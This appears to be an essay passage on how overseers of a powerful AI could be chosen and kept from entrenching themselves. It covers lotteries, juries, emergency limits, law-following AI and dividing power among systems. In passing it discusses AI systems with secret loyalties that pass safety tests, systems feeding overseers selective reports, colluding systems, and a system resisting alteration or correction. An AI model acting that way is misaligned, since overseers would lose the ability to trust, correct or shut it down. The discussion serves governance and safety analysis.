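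Conti and Seele propose filling AI ethics boards by "qualified informed lotteries", a two-step process that combines sortition with the participation and deliberation of a citizens' assembly. They expect this to reduce the industry's influence over boards, make it harder for companies to use boards for show, and give the public more reason to accept the boards' decisions.

The first of these benefits is the most convincing. A company that picks its own critics will probably pick mild ones, and a lottery would prevent this if the company did not also control the qualifications. But a lottery would not change what the company has to do with the board's advice. Google could have closed a randomly selected council in a week just as easily, and might have got better publicity from it in the meantime, since nobody could have accused the company of choosing the members. Sortition would therefore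 do little about ethicswashing unless the board could also delay a product or publish its findings.

### Standing juries for general AI

The most ambitious proposal is in Antoine Vergne's *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, a reply to Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, who compare advanced AI to oil. A government with oil revenue can neglect its citizens because it doesn't depend on their work. Drago and Laine fear that the owners of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do most human jobs, would have equally little reason to invest in people. Vergne shares their aim of making institutions more democratic, but thinks elections are too slow to keep up with AI companies and too open to lobbying.

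He proposes standing citizens' assemblies, with separate juries working in parallel on safety, the economic transition, rights and justice, and resources shared worldwide. A "meta-jury" would settle conflicts between the juries. A public ledger would record every hearing, vote and expert briefing. Open-source AI assistants would translate evidence for the jurors, look for counterarguments and run simulations.

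Dividing the work would let each jury learn one subject, and the ledger would help new jurors find their predecessors' decisions without asking a permanent official. Vergne also has some evidence that assemblies can work across borders. European Union institutions have held ten panels with about 2,000 randomly selected citizens in total from its member states.

His evidence on speed and results is weaker. He claims that random panels can match the pace of technological change, but his main example, the French climate convention, met over about nine months, in which time AI companies can release several models. He also says that France has implemented more than 60% of the convention's proposals, a figure much closer to the government's account than to Reporterre's count of proposals adopted unchanged. Jurors who used AI assistants to find the counterarguments would depend on those assistants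 to identify what the experts had left out. Even if the code were open source and outsiders could inspect it, jurors could not tell from it whether a particular answer was misleading.

The biggest gap in Vergne's proposal is enforcement. He wants the assemblies to be "sovereign" over AI, but he does not explain what would happen if a company ignored a jury's decision, or who would make it comply. The oil comparison makes this omission more serious, because owners of AGI who no longer needed citizens' work would also have less reason to obey a citizens' jury.

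## Could a combined arrangement hold, and who would enforce it?

Sortition, rotation and term limits each leave at least one route to entrenchment open, so a designer would probably try to combine them. The following arrangement is an illustration for testing that idea. Nobody has proposed it in this form, and its numbers are invented.

| Body | How members get in | Term | Powers |
|---|---|---|---|
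| Board of 60 specialists | Lottery among people certified by at least two of three independent bodies | Four years, once only, with 15 seats changing each year | Instructs, corrects and can shut down the system |
| Jury of 501 citizens | Compulsory lottery among all adults, held afresh for each question | About two weeks | Approves irreversible acts and changes of mandate by a three-fifths vote |
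| Audit panel of 51 citizens | Separate compulsory lottery | One year | Investigates overseers when they leave and for ten years afterwards |

No company could have more than three former employees on the board. Any fifteen members could send a decision to the jury if they thought the majority had wrongly treated it as reversible. Because no member could serve a second term, the board would need 450 different specialists over thirty years, and a country with only 600 would soon run short.

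### Packing, jobs and briefings

A company that wanted to control the board would probably start with the pool of certified specialists. Suppose its allies make up 600 of 2,000. If nobody left the pool, the company would have to add 800 more allies to reach half. To add them all in one year, it would need to win over two of the three certifying bodies, and anyone who compared that year's list with the previous one would notice 800 new names from the same background. Over twenty years, it would need to add only forty a year, and it might do so honestly by training more people than anyone else. The limit on former employees would then help more than the certifiers, although it would miss allies who had never worked for the company.

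The jury is the second safeguard, because its members are drawn by lot from all adults and so nobody can pack it. Even a captured board could not take an openly irreversible step without the jury's approval. The board could still do a lot of damage through ordinary instructions, or by failing to shut the system down when it should.

The audit panel is meant to guard against bribery through later jobs. A ten-year ban on working for AI developers, with a generous pension in return, would remove the most obvious reward. Fifteen overseers would leave each year, so the panel would have about 150 to watch at any time, which is manageable. But a company could still hire an overseer's daughter, or wait until the eleventh year and hire the overseer. The ban would also be a much greater sacrifice for a specialist of thirty-five than for one of sixty, so it might leave the board with few people who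 had worked on recent systems.

The arrangement protects less well against someone who controls the briefings. Jurors would hear opposing advocates, and dissenting board members could demand a jury. If a company had captured 70% of the pool, the board would still have at least fifteen independent members about five times in six. But those members could object only to what they knew about. The board, the jury and the auditors would all depend on evidence that the system had produced or filtered, so false or selective reports could mislead all three.

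### Emergencies, and what happened in Rome

The arrangement would need an exception for emergencies, because two weeks is a long time during a pandemic. But a board could declare an emergency to avoid the jury, so the exception should be limited. For example, the board could take only reversible measures, which would lapse after fourteen days unless a new jury renewed them.

Rome's six-month limit on dictators served a similar purpose. A consul named the dictator and by custom chose someone else, so the person who declared the emergency did not get the extra power. Rome stopped appointing dictators after 202 BC. Sulla revived the office 120 years later, after his army took the city in a civil war. An assembly passed a law that made him dictator with no time limit so that he could reorganise the state. He published lists of enemies whom anyone could kill for a reward, rewrote much of the constitution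 and then resigned voluntarily.

Julius Caesar resigned his first dictatorship after eleven days in 49 BC, but he obtained the office again for a year in 48, for ten years in 46 and for life in early 44, shortly before a group of senators murdered him. Mark Antony then passed a law abolishing the dictatorship. This did not restore the republic, because Caesar's heir Augustus ruled Rome without using the title.

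Sulla and Caesar avoided the six-month limit on dictators by obtaining new legal powers to which it did not apply, from bodies that could hardly refuse. A common explanation is that Rome's armies had changed. Early dictators led citizens who expected to go back to their farms, while Sulla's soldiers depended on him for land and money. The six-month limit worked as long as a dictator who overstayed could not count on his army.

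Rost cites the philosopher Giorgio Agamben's warning that emergency powers tend to become normal and to expand. The illustrative arrangement could guard against this by forbidding emergency measures that extend anyone's term, postpone a lottery or change who can serve on a jury. It offers no good solution when only an irreversible act within the hour can stop a catastrophe. A board allowed to act alone in such emergencies could invent one, but people might die if it had to wait for the jury to assemble.

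### New rules and expired overseers

Overseers could also escape a term limit by rewriting it. To prevent this, the arrangement could require two separate juries, a year apart, to approve any rule change, and could apply new term limits only to people who had not yet taken office. If 55% of adults favoured a change, one jury would reach the three-fifths threshold about 1% of the time, and both would do so about once in 6,000 attempts. A change would therefore need broad support that lasted at least a year.

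A board could change the system's mandate without changing its wording, for example by having engineers retrain the system to treat a hostile newspaper as a threat to humanity. Retraining would therefore have to count as a change of mandate, and somebody outside the board would have to check that nobody had secretly retrained it.

The last and simplest attack is for the overseers to keep giving orders after their terms end. The jury could condemn them and the auditors could publish a report, but neither could use force. The overseers' credentials could expire automatically, but this would not help if they could make the system accept expired ones. None of the three bodies can stop overseers who refuse to leave, so the arrangement needs an enforcer.

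### Could the system refuse their orders?

A president who overstays normally needs soldiers, police and officials to obey him. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) call this dependence on a diverse and imperfectly loyal workforce a significant safeguard against tyranny. They fear the safeguard will disappear if governments replace people with AI agents that do whatever they are told.

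*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways AI could help a small group seize power. Leaders could replace their staff with AI systems loyal to them personally. Developers could build systems with secret loyalties that pass every safety test. A few people could keep the best tools for strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons design to themselves. Overseers who refused to leave would already control an obedient system with most of these abilities, so they might not need to conspire with anyone.

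O'Keefe and colleagues propose that AI agents obey their users but refuse illegal orders. They contrast this with "AI henchmen", which would break the law whenever the benefit to their users outweighed the risk of getting caught. Punishment afterwards is a poor substitute for refusal. In one of their examples, a prison warden forges a doctor's note to deny a prisoner medicine, and the prisoner suffers permanent damage to his eyesight. In the United States he could sue a human warden. If an AI agent had run the prison and done the same, he might have nobody to sue, because the agent is not legally a person and the state may be immune.

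*The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) says the central innovation of the law-following AI proposal is that it gives AI agents legal duties without the full rights of legal persons. This would suit a protective superintelligence, which could have a duty to refuse overseers whose terms have expired without any right to choose their replacements.

Much of the checking would be easy. Before obeying an order, the system could confirm that the lottery had selected the people who signed it, that their terms had not ended and, if the act was irreversible, that a jury had approved it. The system could probably understand the rules. According to O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, GPT-3.5 earned no better than a B in law school exams in 2022, while OpenAI's o3 earned several A+ grades in 2025. But exam results do not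 show whether a system will apply the law against the people who control it.

Cases in which people disagree about the law are harder. If the system relied on its own judgment, it might act on a conclusion that no lawyer would accept. It could instead predict what a court would decide, but many disputes about official powers never reach a court. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues add that the system must not count on its own ability to bribe judges or hide evidence. By the same logic, it should not treat the likely verdict of a court packed by the overseers as a reason to obey them. Even deferring to ordinary legal authority could be a problem, because the American president can issue interpretations of the law that bind the executive branch, and a system that always accepted them would offer little protection against a president.

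If every such system followed the courts, a single judge might be able to change how all of them behaved. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues suggest that a panel of judges chosen at random from around the country should hear these cases first. This would extend sortition from choosing overseers to enforcing the rules. A faction with the support of a tenth of the judges would pick a friendly one if it could choose where to sue, but it would have a majority on a random panel of three only 2.8% of the time.

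### Who controls the enforcer?

Asking the system to enforce limits on its overseers is circular, because anyone who can alter the system can alter what it refuses to do. At first the developers can do this, and they could train it to obey them after their authority had ended. Later the overseers can, because they need some way to correct a faulty system, and they could use it to remove the refusal. A system that resisted alteration would protect the term limit, but nobody could correct it if it had misunderstood the limit. Accepting every alteration would make the system easy to correct, but it would not stop a board determined to stay in office.

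Designers could make this harder by dividing the power to alter the system. Retraining might need signatures from the board, a citizen jury and an institution in another country. Before the new version replaced the old one, it would be tested with thousands of simulated orders from overseers whose terms had ended. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues also suggest computer chips that would run only AI agents certified as law-following. Advanced chips are a promising point of control because they are easy to count and come from only a few suppliers.

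All these measures depend on other people, such as the certifiers, the chip makers and the guards at the data centre. A board that controlled these people would also control enforcement. Rost's condition for any shutdown power is that the authority must belong to identifiable human institutions, and using it must not require abilities greater than theirs. A power switch in a building that the overseers do not guard meets this condition better than a refusal written into software, at least while the system has no copies elsewhere.

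The system's refusal would still be worth having. Overseers who could otherwise stay in power by ignoring the end of their terms would have to retrain or deceive the system, which would probably take more people and time and leave more evidence. That might give a court or a foreign government a chance to stop them, provided the overseers could not already use the system against that court or government.

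### When enforcement works too well

The kind of law that Michels saw weaken over time might last indefinitely if AI enforced it. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) argues that artificial general intelligence, defined there as AI able to do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person, would make extremely stable institutions feasible.

They first argue that an institution could store its goals in an AI mind, which people could question about situations the founders had never imagined. The institution could protect this record by keeping several copies and going with the majority. If each copy had an independent 1% chance of corruption, a majority of five copies would be wrong about once in 100,000 times, and a majority of eleven about once in two billion. The same formula gives the chance that a panel is captured, but computer errors are much more likely to be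 independent than human loyalties are.

The institution would then have to stop its AI systems from changing their goals as they learned. It could test them constantly, have copies with less exposure to new ideas supervise them, and restart the original version to settle difficult questions. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* compares restarting the original to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what the American constitution means and treating their answers as final. If the institution had no military or economic rival, it could also watch everyone else closely enough to prevent a rebellion.

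Finnveden and colleagues think such an institution could last for millions of years. They are less confident about trillions, but put the probability that this is feasible at 20% or more. They don't estimate how likely anyone is to build one, and they are less certain that goal drift can be controlled than they are about the rest of their argument. AI of roughly human ability would be enough for their argument to hold.

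The economist Bryan Caplan thought that the succession of leaders was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggests that the average dictator would have stayed in power only four years longer without ageing. New leaders may therefore matter more for changing a regime's ideas than for shortening its rule. This is an argument for term limits, but binding every new overseer to the founders' views would remove much of the benefit.

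A perfectly enforced lottery could preserve a mistake in the same way. If the Athenians had built a guardian to protect their system of government, it might still be excluding women, slaves and resident foreigners from the draw. A smaller oversight could also be disastrous. If a pandemic prevented the lottery for several years, the last lawful overseers' terms would end, the system would refuse their orders, and nobody would have the authority to correct it or shut it down. By contrast, when COVID-19 disrupted the internet's key ceremonies, the people in charge could change the schedule.

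The workshop proceedings raise a similar concern about ordinary law. Regulators enforce European data-protection rules selectively, and automatic monitoring of every website could give rarely enforced rules effects that legislators never intended. People often dislike perfect enforcement even of rules they support, such as traffic laws.

Finnveden and colleagues suggest designing an institution so that only a few accepted processes, such as democratic voting, can change it. In the illustrative arrangement, two juries could change any rule, including the rule about who could serve on a jury. The system would enforce only the procedure. That seems much safer than enforcing the founders' opinions, but people outside the jury pool would still depend on those inside it to let them in.

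The system should also require perfect credentials for any order that would expand its powers, but it could accept an order to stop from a wider group, perhaps including a jury acting without the board. That way, the system could still be shut down after a term had expired. But this would give an enemy more people to bribe or threaten before an attack.

### Dividing the power instead

A stronger objection to the combined arrangement is that nobody should build an office so powerful that the capture of one board could be impossible to undo. On this view, several AI systems should share the work and answer to different governments, courts and independent bodies. Lotteries and term limits would still be useful, but much less would depend on any one of them.

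Finnveden and colleagues report Caplan's argument that Soviet party members lost faith in their system partly because they could see richer and happier societies elsewhere. A single world authority would leave people with no such comparison. Rost argues that polycentric governance, in which many centres share authority, preserves diversity, backups and room for experiment, all of which a single higher authority would reduce. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend sharing access to the most advanced systems and buying AI for critical government work from several independent suppliers.

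Dividing power also undercuts the weakest assumption in Finnveden and colleagues' argument for permanent lock-in, that an institution has uncontested military and economic dominance. If no institution has that dominance, a captured board still has rivals who can expose it, offer refuge to its critics or resist it by force.

However, more systems provide more targets. Suppose there are three, each with an independent 10% chance of capture in a decade. The chance that all three are captured is 0.1%, but the chance that at least one is captured is 27%. If a single captured system could release an engineered virus, the world would be less safe with three than with one. The systems' owners might also race to make them stronger or go to war, which is part of what a protective superintelligence was supposed to prevent.

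Dividing one task between the systems would help with this. One could detect threats, a second could check the evidence and a third could control the equipment needed to act, with each answering to a different institution. Nobody could then use the arrangement without capturing all three. But any one of them could block it, so the 27% would become the chance that a captured system could prevent a response to a real threat. This risk is better than the original one if most threats develop slowly, but worse if some leave only hours to respond.

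The division might not last either. One system could pull ahead of the others, the systems could collude, or their governments could agree to end it. Finnveden and colleagues point out that rivals could design an AI to enforce a compromise between them. This would help them keep their promises but could also lock in whatever they had agreed to.

Dividing power among several systems seems the better starting point wherever the work allows it. Forecasting, monitoring and auditing do not require one system to control everything, and if one system made a mistake, others could correct it. The case for a single guardian is strongest for dangers that any one careless or hostile group could unleash, because protection against them is only as good as its weakest part. If such dangers made a single guardian necessary, its builders would be asking everyone else to rely on term limits that its overseers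 might have the power to ignore.
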